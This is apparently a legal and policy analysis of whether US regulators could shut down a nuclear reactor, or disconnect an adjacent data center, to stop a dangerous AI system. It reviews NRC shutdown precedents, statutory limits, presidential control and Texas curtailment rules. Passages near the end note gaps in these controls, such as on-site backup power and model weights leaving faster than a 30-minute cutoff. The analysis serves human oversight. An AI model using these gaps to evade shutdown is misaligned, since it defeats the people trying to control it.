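After the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the history of US commercial nuclear power, the NRC took a month to get similar reactors shut down, and did so by agreement with their owners. Two weeks before the accident, it had shut down five plants in two days because of a flawed calculation. The difference seems to come more from how clearly the NRC could identify a defect than from the size of the danger.

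### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a report that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. Inspectors investigated, and on March 31 the agency issued an immediately effective order against the owner, Philadelphia Electric. Unit 2 was already down for refueling, so in practice the order shut down only Unit 3.

The NRC issued the order a week after the report. The equipment was working, but the license depended on alert operators, and the NRC concluded that it could not trust the people running the plant or the managers who had tolerated their conduct. The company replaced managers and retrained staff. Unit 2 restarted in spring 1989 and Unit 3 late that year. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and also fined individual operators.

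The NRC appears not to have ordered a running commercial power reactor to stop since Peach Bottom, almost forty years ago.

### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

In August 2001, after inspectors at some plants found cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor lid, the NRC asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect those tubes by December 31. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait for a refueling outage at the end of March 2002. NRC staff doubted this was safe and in November drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year.

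The NRC never issued the order to shut down Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, offered to start its planned outage earlier, on February 16, 2002, and the NRC accepted. In early March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football into the reactor's lid. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

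The NRC confirmed in a letter that month that the plant would stay shut, and it didn't allow a restart until March 2004. Its inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy had in large part influenced the agency's decision on the shutdown date. Congress's auditors found in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down. Geisen, the employee whom the agency later barred, was also convicted of making false statements to it about the plant's condition, so the staff had negotiated the date partly on false information.

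Davis-Besse weakens any claim that a strong legal power leads to a quick shutdown. The NRC staff had a draft order ready and the authority to issue it, but they were not certain about the danger. The company had a plausible technical argument and got six more weeks of operation.

| Case | Why the NRC acted | How the reactors stopped | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five plants, March 1979 | Error in earthquake calculations | Order | 48 hours from the order |
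| Seven sister reactors, 1979 | Accident at Three Mile Island | Agreement, then confirming orders | About a month or more after the accident |
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Operators asleep on duty | Immediately effective order | About a week from the report |
| Davis-Besse, 2001–2002 | Possible cracks in the reactor lid | Agreement; drafted order never issued | Over six months from the NRC's first request |

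In all four cases, deciding to shut down the reactor took far longer than shutting it down. A government that already wanted a reactor shut down could save most of the decision time, but it would still have to give a reason the NRC could lawfully use.

### Why the crew would probably obey

A reactor's control room always has staff, and NRC rules allow only licensed operators to handle the controls. A single running unit normally needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on shift. Each holds a personal NRC license, which the agency can suspend or revoke, and the agency can also issue orders directly to individual operators. An operator who obeyed an employer's instruction to ignore a shutdown order would risk losing their career and possibly going to prison.

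The NRC also has resident inspectors, who work at the plant full-time and have the same access as its regular staff. They aren't allowed to operate the controls, but they can go to the control room and see whether the reactor has stopped. Few other industries have a federal official on site who could confirm compliance within minutes, and the data center has no equivalent inspector.

The law backs this power with civil penalties of up to $372,240 per violation per day. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* reports that the NRC left the maximum unchanged this year. A 1,260-megawatt reactor selling power at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $1.5 million a day, roughly four times the fine for one violation. Fines alone might not deter a determined owner, but the threat of losing the license would, because a plant worth billions of dollars is worth very little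 without one.

Willfully violating an NRC order can also be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the person meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The NRC refers such cases to the Justice Department. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, and an owner who defied the injunction would be in contempt of court.

No US reactor owner seems to have openly refused a shutdown order, so these penalties are untested against open defiance. Owners complied in 1979 and 1987, but they expected to restart and needed the agency's approval. An owner facing permanent closure would have less reason to cooperate, although its operators could still lose their own licenses.

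### What the armed guards mean

Nuclear plants have some of the heaviest private security in the country. NRC rules require at least ten armed responders on site at all times, and many plants have more. Each plant must be able to defend against well-trained, violent attackers who may have inside help. Fences, vehicle barriers and identity checks surround the reactor and its safety equipment. Guards may use deadly force to protect themselves or others, and in other situations if state law allows it.

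The NRC has used orders to tighten security rules without shutting down any reactors. In February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks, it ordered all 104 commercial reactors to adopt extra protection immediately. NRC's *Security Orders* lists further orders in 2003 on access to the plants, guard training and the kind of attack that plants must be ready to resist.

An ordinary shutdown order reaches the control room by telephone and the plant's own crew carries it out, so the plant's guards don't get in the way. They matter only if the owner refuses. The NRC has no armed force to send. Federal marshals could enforce a court order, and the guards would have no right to resist them, but guards could mistake marshals who arrived without warning for the attackers they train to stop. Officials would have to tell the plant's security managers in advance, which gives up any surprise.

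Even inside the plant, untrained officers would need the operators' cooperation to shut down and cool the reactor safely. Damaging equipment to force a shutdown could cause an accident, and deliberate damage to a nuclear plant is a federal crime. Force therefore seems useful mainly for removing managers who stop the crew from obeying a shutdown order.

The guards are there to protect the reactor. A data center next door and, at many plants, much of the switchyard would normally lie outside the plant's protected area. Officials who only wanted to disconnect the data center might therefore not have to pass the guards' inner fence, though they would still need qualified staff to open the right breaker.

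Federal law also lets the NRC authorize guards to carry more powerful weapons than state law might allow. In February 2026 the agency dropped a plan to extend that authority for the protection of spent fuel, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC to Bureaucrats*. Plants' existing protection stays in place.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The NRC does not appear to have ordered any operating power reactor to shut down in 2025 or 2026. Between 2022 and 2024, its significant enforcement actions against operating power reactors were 30 notices of violation, with no fines or orders. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it decided that no US plant needed to stop, and it did not order safety improvements until March 2012.

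The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, down from 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These totals include actions against individuals and users of radioactive materials, so they are a poor measure of how willing the agency would be to stop a reactor.

The NRC's legal power to shut down a reactor has hardly changed. In November 2025 the agency rescinded some of its procedural rules under an executive order to reform it (Clark, Matthews and Polonsky, 2025, *New Rule Shows NRC Willing To Move Fast To Reform Regs*). It kept the rule on immediately effective orders, and a March 2026 amendment extended that rule's provisions to reactors licensed under a new framework, Part 53. The NRC (2026) also revised its Enforcement Policy in February, but the changes it listed concern matters such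 as lost radioactive sources and how staff classify violations, not the power to issue orders.

Inspection is changing more. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the commissioners told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". The commissioners also approved replacing eight of the 11 security inspection procedures with two annual ones. Since May 18, 2026, inspectors have no longer had to report every shortcoming in a plant's performance as a finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

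If the agency spends less time looking for problems, it may find it harder to gather evidence for a shutdown order, even though the standard of evidence hasn't changed. The Peach Bottom order depended on someone reporting that operators were sleeping and on inspectors checking the report quickly. Supporters can argue that the change lets inspectors concentrate on serious risks.

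## Whether a reactor can lawfully be shut down because of its customer

The NRC's major shutdowns all responded to a problem at the plant or among the people running it, such as doubtful earthquake calculations or sleeping operators. An order that stopped a healthy reactor because of what a customer does with the electricity would be new, and no court seems to have considered one. A government lawyer would probably argue for it like this:

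1. The NRC may suspend a reactor's license to protect public health and safety or the common defense and security.
2. A dangerous AI system on the co-located campus threatens one of these.
3. The NRC may therefore stop the reactor.

The conclusion also depends on the shutdown reducing the danger. If the data center could keep running on a second power supply or long-lasting backup, the plant's owner could challenge the order as pointless.

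### What the Atomic Energy Act covers

Nobody would dispute the first premise, because the Atomic Energy Act names both purposes many times. The dispute would be over how broad those purposes are, because the Act defines "common defense and security" only as the common defense and security of the United States and doesn't define public health and safety.

The licensing provisions mostly apply these purposes to nuclear material and the machines that use it. According to the text on govinfo, the federal document site, an applicant must give the NRC enough information to find that the "utilization or production of special nuclear material" will accord with the common defense and security and adequately protect the public. Special nuclear material includes the enriched uranium in a reactor's fuel. A government lawyer could argue that fissioning uranium to power a dangerous AI is a use that harms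 the common defense. But it is more natural to read the provision as covering the plant's use of uranium, not the data center's use of the resulting electricity.

The government could also rely on the U.S. Code provision that lets the NRC revoke a license over conditions that would have justified refusing it. If the NRC could refuse to license a new reactor whose only purpose was to run a rogue AI system, it could arguably revoke the license of an existing reactor that had come to serve only that purpose. But this argument depends on what the NRC may consider when it decides whether to grant a license.

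### Warm water and Cuban bombers

In *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, read "public health and safety" narrowly, though the phrase sounds broad enough to cover an AI system that could kill people. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had permitted a group of utilities to build the Vermont Yankee reactor on the Connecticut River. New Hampshire, on the opposite bank, wanted to show that the plant's warm cooling water would harm fish and leave the river less able to absorb treated sewage. The Commission refused to hear the evidence because the harm had nothing to do with radiation. A U.S. Senate committee had also learned in the 1960s that the agency thought it lacked the authority to impose license conditions for that kind of pollution.

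The judges sympathized with New Hampshire but ruled against it. They concluded that Congress "had in mind only the special hazards of radioactivity" when it passed the 1954 Act. The agency had followed that reading consistently, the congressional committee that supervised it had not objected, and bills to make it responsible for heat as well had not passed.

The ruling is a serious obstacle to the second premise. The warm water would have come straight from the reactor's cooling system, while harm from an AI system would reach the public through a generator, a private line, a data center and a developer's software. A gas plant could also power the same system. If Congress left the heat outside the regulator's authority, it is hard to see how it included harm from AI.

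Environmental law has since widened what the agency considers. In the late 1970s the NRC ordered the owner of the planned Seabrook plant in New Hampshire to reroute its transmission lines to limit environmental damage. In 1978 the First Circuit rejected the company's argument that the Atomic Energy Act gave the NRC no such power. The court also rejected a claim that the order intruded on the state's authority, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Serv. Co. of N.H. v. NRC*. The NRC can therefore consider effects beyond the plant site, including those of its transmission lines.

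That authority probably doesn't extend to what happens inside a customer's computers. Environmental law concerns effects on the physical environment, and the Supreme Court has limited how far agencies must trace those effects. In 1983 it held that the NRC did not have to consider neighbors' psychological distress over the restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1. In 2025 it held that an agency reviewing one project need not study the effects of separate projects.

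The phrase "common defense and security" seems to give the government a stronger argument, but the D.C. Circuit read it narrowly in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). A Miami resident wanted the agency to consider a bombing attack from Cuba before it allowed two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of the city. The agency refused, and the court upheld the refusal. The judges thought Congress had in mind keeping enough nuclear material for the military, preventing the loss or theft of material in private hands, and denying material and secrets to disloyal people. A commercial AI system doesn't obviously fit any of these purposes.

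The government could still cite the same decision in its favor. The court held that the agency was allowed, but not required, to leave enemy attack out of its reviews. It also described the Act as "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gives the agency. This argument has been weaker since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Congress can still leave a judgment to an agency, and the two sides would argue over whether it had done so here.

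### What adequate evidence would have to show

Even if the NRC could consider a danger from AI, it would need adequate evidence to make the order effective immediately. Its staff evaluate reactors, not AI models, so they would rely on another agency's sworn account, some of it perhaps classified. The plant's owner would be in a weak position to respond. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, a motion against immediate effect must state its reasons "with particularity" and include affidavits or other evidence, but the owner may know almost nothing about the data center's AI model.

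An order would therefore probably survive an early dispute over the facts, but it would be much more vulnerable on the law. The adequate-evidence test measures how well the facts support the NRC's stated ground, but it can't extend the Atomic Energy Act to a new kind of danger. If complete logs proved that an AI system had attacked a bank, the reactor's owner could accept them and still argue that the NRC has no power over attacks on banks.

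The NRC would have even more trouble ordering the data center itself to stop. The rule lets it serve orders on a licensee or another person "subject to the Commission's jurisdiction", which includes contractors and suppliers whose work affects a plant's licensed activities. A customer that only receives electricity and holds no nuclear material seems to fall outside that jurisdiction.

### A campus that endangers the plant

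The second premise is easiest to prove when the campus threatens the adjacent reactor. NRC rules require owners to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response from cyberattack, and to report within an hour any attack that has impaired them. If an AI on the campus broke into those systems, the NRC would have an ordinary safety reason to act, and it would hardly matter that the intruder was an AI.

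Large, sudden swings in the campus's demand could also justify an order. The plant's records of voltage, turbine speed and reactor trips would supply the evidence, so no one would have to explain what the computers were doing. If the owner had connected the campus without a license amendment because it expected few disconnections, and they then happened every month, the NRC could find that the plant was running outside its safety analysis.

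In November 1972, three hijackers circled the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee in an airliner and threatened to crash into it. According to Deinken, in *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*, officials ordered the plant to suspend operations because of the threat, although the Atomic Energy Commission maintained that a crash might have released only a little radiation. The government owned Oak Ridge, so it didn't have to suspend a private company's license.

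In this situation the NRC could modify the license rather than stop the reactor, forbidding the owner from supplying the campus over the private line until the problem was fixed. The campus would lose its main power supply, but the reactor would keep running for everyone else. Of the NRC's possible actions against a co-located campus, this one seems most likely to survive an appeal.

A government worried mainly about the AI would take a legal risk if it cited load swings as an excuse to shut down the reactor. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because it found the commerce secretary's stated reason contrived. A reactor owner could cite that decision if emails showed that officials had chosen their target before looking for a safety problem.

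### A campus that endangers people elsewhere

The legal dispute is hardest when the reactor is running normally but the AI system it powers is attacking hospitals or military networks. Both sides have some basis for their position.

The government's lawyers would start with the Act's opening declaration, under which the "paramount objective" of atomic energy policy is to contribute as much as possible to the common defense and security. They would add that another section lets the NRC regulate the use of nuclear material to minimize danger to "life or property", without mentioning radiation. They would argue that Congress wrote flexible terms in 1954 because it couldn't foresee every threat. Their case would be strongest if an AI system were attacking the regional grid, since losing the grid would deprive many reactors of offsite power. The danger would also be close to the NRC's traditional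 work if the system attacked another nuclear plant or helped someone steal nuclear material.

The owner would argue that none of this concerns the reactor it is licensed to run. In 1965, the congressional committee overseeing the agency described the agency's regulatory role as covering the "special hazards" of nuclear facilities, and an AI system is no more dangerous when it runs on nuclear power than when it runs on gas. The Act also leaves the sale and transmission of nuclear electricity to other regulators. If the NRC could shut down a reactor because of one customer's conduct, it could in principle do the same when the customer was a chemical plant or a weapons factory. Nuclear plants supply nearly a fifth of US electricity, and the Supreme Court now expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power that large.

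The owner has the better argument, at least where the danger has no connection with a nuclear plant or nuclear material. The grid attack is a closer case, but the NRC would have to explain why it should shut down the one reactor that powers the AI system instead of telling every plant to prepare for losing offsite power. It might reply that a shutdown would end the attack sooner. During a real emergency, judges would probably be more sympathetic to that argument than the cases from the 1960s suggest.

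### A customer that defies another agency

A third data center might pose no direct threat to anyone but belong to a company that has ignored an order from another part of the government, for example to withdraw an AI model or admit inspectors. The NRC's case for a shutdown is weakest here, because the plant's owner has broken no nuclear rule and suspending its license would punish one company for another's disobedience.

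In the Vermont Yankee dispute, the agency told the court that a nuclear license did not relieve the utilities of their duty to obey the state and federal authorities responsible for water pollution, and it left enforcement to those authorities. A regulator that wanted to stop a defiant AI developer would likewise have to use its own powers or ask a court to enforce its order.

The answer could change if one company owned both the reactor and the data center. If its managers lied to federal officials about the data center, the NRC might have reason to doubt what they said about the reactor. A material false statement to the NRC itself is a ground for revoking the license. Even then, the NRC would be judging the managers' honesty, not the AI system.

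### When Congress declares war or a national emergency

One provision, 42 U.S.C. 2138, comes much closer to giving the NRC the power it would need. When Congress declares a state of war or national emergency, the NRC may suspend any license it has granted under the Atomic Energy Act if it judges this necessary to the common defense and security. It may also recover special nuclear material, order a licensed plant to operate, and enter a plant to do either.

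The power to suspend doesn't depend on a defect or violation at the plant. In a declared war, the NRC could plausibly find that a reactor powering an enemy-controlled AI system had to shut down. The owner could still argue that "common defense and security" has the narrow meaning it had in the Turkey Point case, but that argument would be harder to make about a provision Congress wrote for wartime.

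The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) matching regulation, *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* (10 CFR 50.103), dates from 1956 and also requires Congress to make the declaration. It is still in the July 2026 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. A parallel rule in the Code with the same title covers licenses to hold nuclear material, so a declaration would also let the NRC suspend the licenses of companies that make reactor fuel.

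A presidential declaration of emergency would probably not be enough, because the nuclear provision refers only to a declaration by Congress. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which lets them activate powers that other statutes reserve for an emergency, and a government lawyer could argue that the act covers this power too. But Congress has treated the two kinds of declaration differently elsewhere. One military statute allows full mobilization of reserve forces in an emergency that Congress declares, and the next allows a smaller mobilization in one that the President declares.

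Congress can act quickly when it agrees. It declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But since 1942 it has only authorized the use of military force, without declaring war. If Congress were united enough to declare an AI emergency, it could also pass a law that dealt with the data center directly, which would be simpler than shutting down the reactor.

### Compelled operation and compensation

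The emergency provision also allows the NRC to force a plant to run. A President who considered an AI campus essential to a war effort could therefore want to use the provision to keep its reactor running. Two other provisions allow the government to operate a plant without a declaration by Congress.

| Provision | When it applies | What the NRC may do | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2138 | Congress has declared war or a national emergency | Suspend licenses, recover nuclear material, order plants to run | For damage from recovering material or running a plant |
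| 42 U.S.C. 2236(c) | The NRC has revoked a license, or finds a case of "extreme importance" to national defense or public health | Recover nuclear material; in the extreme case, also enter and operate the plant before the usual procedures | For use of the plant |
| 42 U.S.C. 2238 | The NRC has revoked a license, but the public or a government production program needs the plant | Take possession and keep the plant running | For use of the plant |

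The government might also rely on the "extreme importance" provision. A reactor must be shut down before its fuel can be unloaded, so an order to recover the fuel would require a shutdown. If the government had lawfully taken over a plant, it might also claim the right to leave it off. Both readings are strained. The provision is in the section on revoking licenses, and it seems to let the NRC act early in a revocation case rather than give it a separate power to close plants. Unloading a core also takes days or weeks, although the reactor would shut down at the start.

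Under section 2238, the NRC can keep a reactor running after revoking its license, but it must first consult the state or federal agency with jurisdiction. The plant can then run for as long as the public needs it, or until someone obtains a new license. The version of the NRC's rule on FindLaw, a legal reference site, lets the Department of Energy decide about its own production needs and the NRC decide about the public's needs. If a region were short of power, state officials would probably press the NRC to use this provision.

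The government would owe an owner more for taking over and running a plant than for closing it. Section 2138 requires compensation when the government recovers nuclear material or operates a plant, but it does not mention suspension. The owner of a suspended reactor would have to rely on the Constitution's protection against uncompensated takings, and Second World War cases suggest it might get nothing. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work, and the Supreme Court later refused the mine owners compensation. The Court did make the government pay for losses at a coal mine that officials had seized to prevent a strike. A 30-day suspension of one Susquehanna reactor would cost its owner roughly $45 million, at about $1.5 million a day in sales.

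### Presidential control of the NRC

Congress set up the NRC as an independent commission. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law allows the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That independence has weakened considerably since early 2025.

In February 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that extended White House review to the major rules of independent agencies. It also made the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of law binding on executive branch employees. If the Attorney General concluded that "common defense and security" covered dangerous AI, NRC staff could not officially take the opposite view, though a court could.

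A May 2025 order on NRC reform directed the agency to weigh nuclear power's economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Another order that day directed the energy secretary to start designating certain AI data centers at department sites as critical defense facilities. The administration could order an AI shutdown after a severe enough incident, but its policy has treated nuclear power for AI as a national security asset.

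In June 2025, President Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC, with four years left in his term. Hanson said the President had given no cause. A year later, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the President could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. They reasoned that officers who exercise executive power must answer to the President, and they overruled whatever remained of the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

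Lawyers disagree about how much the decision settled for other agencies. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) reads it as extending to NRC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says more cautiously that similar protections elsewhere appear to be on "precarious legal footing". In *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) quote the Harvard energy lawyer Ari Peskoe, who notes that the ruling doesn't explicitly end the protections at FERC. They also report that Justice Sotomayor's dissent names the NRC among the commissions likely to lose their independence.

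The NRC probably falls under the ruling. The Court treated writing binding rules and deciding cases against private companies as executive work, and the NRC does both. The justices treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its distinct history, but nuclear licensing has no comparable tradition.

Removing commissioners is a slow way to get a shutdown order because the Senate must confirm replacements and the Commission needs three members present to vote. The President could get an order sooner by naming a willing sitting commissioner as chairman, which requires no Senate vote. The new chairman could then try to use the office's emergency powers, but these cover emergencies at nuclear plants or with nuclear materials, not an AI system that threatens only people elsewhere.

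The ruling also does not settle how much control the President has over officials below the commissioners. At the NRC, these may include the executives who can sign orders and the licensing board judges who hear the owner's first challenge. If the President could remove those judges, the owner might trust that hearing less and have more reason to go straight to a federal appeals court. The reactor would normally stay off during the appeal, so a President who wanted to cut off the campus's nuclear supply for only a week or two might succeed even if the court later threw out the order.

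## Orders that disconnect the data center, and orders that keep the plant running

Shutting down a reactor to cut off one customer also takes power from everyone else the plant serves. Stopping both Susquehanna reactors to disconnect a 300-megawatt data center campus would also remove 2,220 megawatts from the PJM grid, more than seven times what the campus would lose.

The loss would matter most when power is short. PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), sent to the energy secretary on May 17 ahead of an early heat wave, forecast less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves at the next day's peak. About 40,400 megawatts of generation were out of service. Losing Susquehanna's exports at that peak would have used up more than a third of the reserves.

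Disconnecting the campus would leave both reactors running, and the power it had been using could go to the grid if the lines had spare capacity. The table compares the two actions at Susquehanna, with its original private wiring, and at Comanche Peak. Comanche Peak is a 2,400-megawatt nuclear plant southwest of Fort Worth, Texas, where Amazon wants to build a campus of up to 1,200 megawatts.

| Site | Action | Power the campus loses (MW) | Change in supply for everyone else (MW) |
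|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna | Stop both reactors | 300 | −2,220 |
| Susquehanna | Disconnect the campus | 300 | Up to +300 |
| Comanche Peak (planned) | Stop both reactors | 1,200 | −1,200 |
| Comanche Peak (planned) | Disconnect the campus | 1,200 | Up to +1,200 |

An official who could either shut down the reactor or disconnect the data center would nearly always disconnect the data center. Nobody would have to cool a recently shut-down reactor, and the plant's owner would lose one customer instead of all the plant's sales.

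### Who can order the campus disconnected

The plant's owner can open the breaker on a private line without an order, though it may owe the customer damages for breaking the supply contract.

If the owner refuses, fewer options remain. The local utility can disconnect only what its own lines feed, and PJM's interruptible services cover only the power a campus draws from the grid. The NRC could forbid the owner to use the private line, but only for a reason that concerns the plant.

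Texas has some of the country's most explicit rules on disconnecting co-located data centers and keeping the plants running. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates a grid that carries about 90 percent of the state's load and has only limited links to its neighbors. FERC therefore has no jurisdiction over wholesale sales, transmission or new connections inside it (Colwell 2026, *Texas And ERCOT*). The state's Public Utility Commission sets the terms instead.

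### Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, makes it easier to cut off large new customers in a shortage. When a grid operator has run out of other options, it orders firm load shed, in which utilities cut off customers who expected uninterrupted service. A power company executive told Utility Dive that millions of Texas households lost power this way in the February 2021 freeze while nearby industrial sites kept running.

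Under the new Texas law, utilities can disconnect loads of 75 megawatts or more that join the grid from January 2026, and these customers must install shutoff equipment before they connect. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, notes that the provision exempts critical loads and requires utilities to coordinate with the customer where they can. In an emergency, ERCOT may also require large customers to run their own generators or cut their consumption, according to Pillsbury. The shutoff equipment could disconnect a campus for any reason, but the law authorizes its use only when electricity is short.

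A campus beside an existing power plant needs a separate approval under section 39.169 of the Texas Utilities Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces in *Co-location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*. The plant's owner must notify ERCOT. Once ERCOT has the information it needs, it has 120 days to study the effect on the grid. The commission then has 60 days to approve the plan, reject it or attach conditions. If it misses that deadline, the plan counts as approved.

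The commission's conditions may require the customer to reduce its load. If the plant was already providing dispatchable capacity (power that the grid operator can call on), the conditions must require it to offer at least as much as before whenever ERCOT expects an emergency.

The section covers plants that had registered as stand-alone generators by September 1, 2025. It exempts plants that registered with a large customer beside them from the start, so these conditions would not apply to a reactor built for a campus and registered that way.

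The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205*, a rule published in April 2026, puts the statutory section into effect. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, lists the standard conditions. The campus must be able to cut its entire consumption within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT, and it isn't paid for doing so. It also can't join the programs that pay other customers to use less, or count generators elsewhere towards its obligation.

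### The wind farm case, docket 59220

The commission first applied these conditions in April 2026, when it voted 5–0 to let a data center draw power directly from an existing wind farm (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*). The site is Goodnight, in Armstrong County. Docket 59220 concerned a second, 260-megawatt AI data center there, which the developer Crusoe planned in partnership with Google. Ensign Infrastructure later took over as the customer. Together, the two data centers could use 525.5 megawatts, about twice the wind farm's maximum of 265.5.

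ERCOT recommended that both data centers disconnect in an emergency. The companies objected that this counted the same wind farm twice. They argued that the law was meant only to make up for the generating capacity that a co-located customer takes from the grid, and that the first data center's obligation already did that. ERCOT answered that, under that reading, a developer could put a huge data center beside a token generator, and ERCOT would be unable to disconnect most of the load in an emergency.

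The commission sided with ERCOT in late July (July 23 according to Construction Dive, July 24 according to White & Case). It reasoned that if only the first data center stopped, the second would use the wind farm's output, and the power would not reach the grid. With the wind farm at full output and the second data center at full load, only 5.5 megawatts would be left to export.

The companies were right that stopping the first data center relieves the grid of about 265 megawatts, as much as the wind farm can ever produce. But on a calm day the second data center would still draw 260 megawatts from other plants during the emergency. The commission's approach covers both windy and calm days, though it stops twice as much computing.

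Crusoe also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and destroy work in progress. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. If the data center doesn't disconnect on its own, the order provides for a breaker to disconnect it. The obligation binds later owners of the equipment, and the commission will review it in three to five years.

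Regulators have therefore approved a procedure for disconnecting a co-located AI campus from its power supply within half an hour, without a hearing at the time. They have also decided that the size of the adjacent generator doesn't limit how much of the campus has to stop.

### What the decision implies for a nuclear plant

The Comanche Peak application will test how far this extends to reactors. Amazon and Vistra, the plant's owner, applied in docket 59399 to connect the 1,200-megawatt campus directly. Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* reports that ERCOT and the commission's staff recommend approval with a 30-minute emergency cutoff, and that the commission must decide by December 12.

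The commission could treat a reactor differently from a wind farm, and White & Case considers it unsettled whether the same conditions will apply to every kind of generator. The case for applying them to a nuclear plant seems stronger than to a wind farm. A reactor's output doesn't depend on the weather, so it probably counts as dispatchable capacity, which the law requires the plant to offer back to the grid before an emergency.

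Amazon has offered to accept a cutoff. *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* (2026), a newsletter from the grid-data company Interconnection.fyi, reports that the applicants promise to make all of the plant's capacity available to the grid within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction. Amazon doesn't expect the campus ever to draw grid power. It plans on-site generators that can meet the campus's whole demand, so in an emergency the reactors' output would go to the grid while the campus ran on those generators.

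This arrangement gives someone trying to stop an AI system only half of what they need. An existing procedure ends the private supply while the reactors stay on, but the computing continues for as long as the backup's fuel lasts. Running the whole campus on diesel would take about 84,000 gallons an hour.

The Texas rules may make full backup more common. After the Goodnight decision, Chris Talley, a co-founder of the company behind the newsletter, wrote on LinkedIn that this kind of co-location "now essentially requires full backup capacity", according to Construction Dive. He later told a reporter that this was an untested assumption. If he is right, rules that make campuses easier to disconnect also give their owners a reason to buy enough backup to keep running when disconnected.

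Thirty minutes is also slow for some AI emergencies. One terabyte of model weights could leave the site in under 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. In the Goodnight case, the commission told ERCOT to give at least an hour's notice when practicable.

Using these powers against an AI system would be untested. ERCOT can give the instruction in a grid emergency, and an AI attacking a bank from the campus would not create one. If ERCOT gave the instruction while the grid had plenty of power, the companies could challenge it. Their case would be much weaker if the AI were attacking the Texas grid itself.

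The Post-Register's *Abbott announces actions protecting residents from Data Center costs* reports that the Texas commission and ERCOT have asked the legislature to clarify their authority over data centers' reliability. They also want it to extend a state infrastructure-protection law to large data centers, so that foreign actors can't use them to threaten the grid.

### The federal emergency power

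Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary a faster and broader power over electricity than FERC has under its ordinary procedures. The secretary can use it in wartime or after determining that an emergency exists. The listed causes of an emergency include "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", a shortage of electricity or of the facilities to generate or transmit it, and "other causes".

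The secretary may then require "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will, in the secretary's judgment, "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The secretary doesn't have to hold a hearing first. This authority also applies in Texas, where the Department of Energy issued an order for ERCOT during the 2021 freeze.

For most of its history the department used the section for storms, heat waves and similar events, usually because a grid operator or plant owner asked. In May 2025 it began using it to stop power plants from retiring. About a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay available. It then issued a similar order for two units at Eddystone, the Pennsylvania plant whose grid rights Constellation later moved to Crane.

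The department has kept such orders in effect by renewing them. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) lists a May 2026 order covering the Eddystone units for 90 days, from May 25 to August 22. ENGIE Resources' *Grid Reliability in Focus* (2026) describes a series of orders that month, mainly for coal and gas units in PJM and MISO, the neighboring grid in the Midwest.

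Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders in court, arguing that a retirement planned years ahead is not an emergency. Their argument also matters for plants that don't burn coal, because if courts let the secretary treat a forecast shortage as an emergency, the secretary has a lot of freedom to decide when the section applies, at least where the problem is electricity supply.

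### Calling on data centers' own generators

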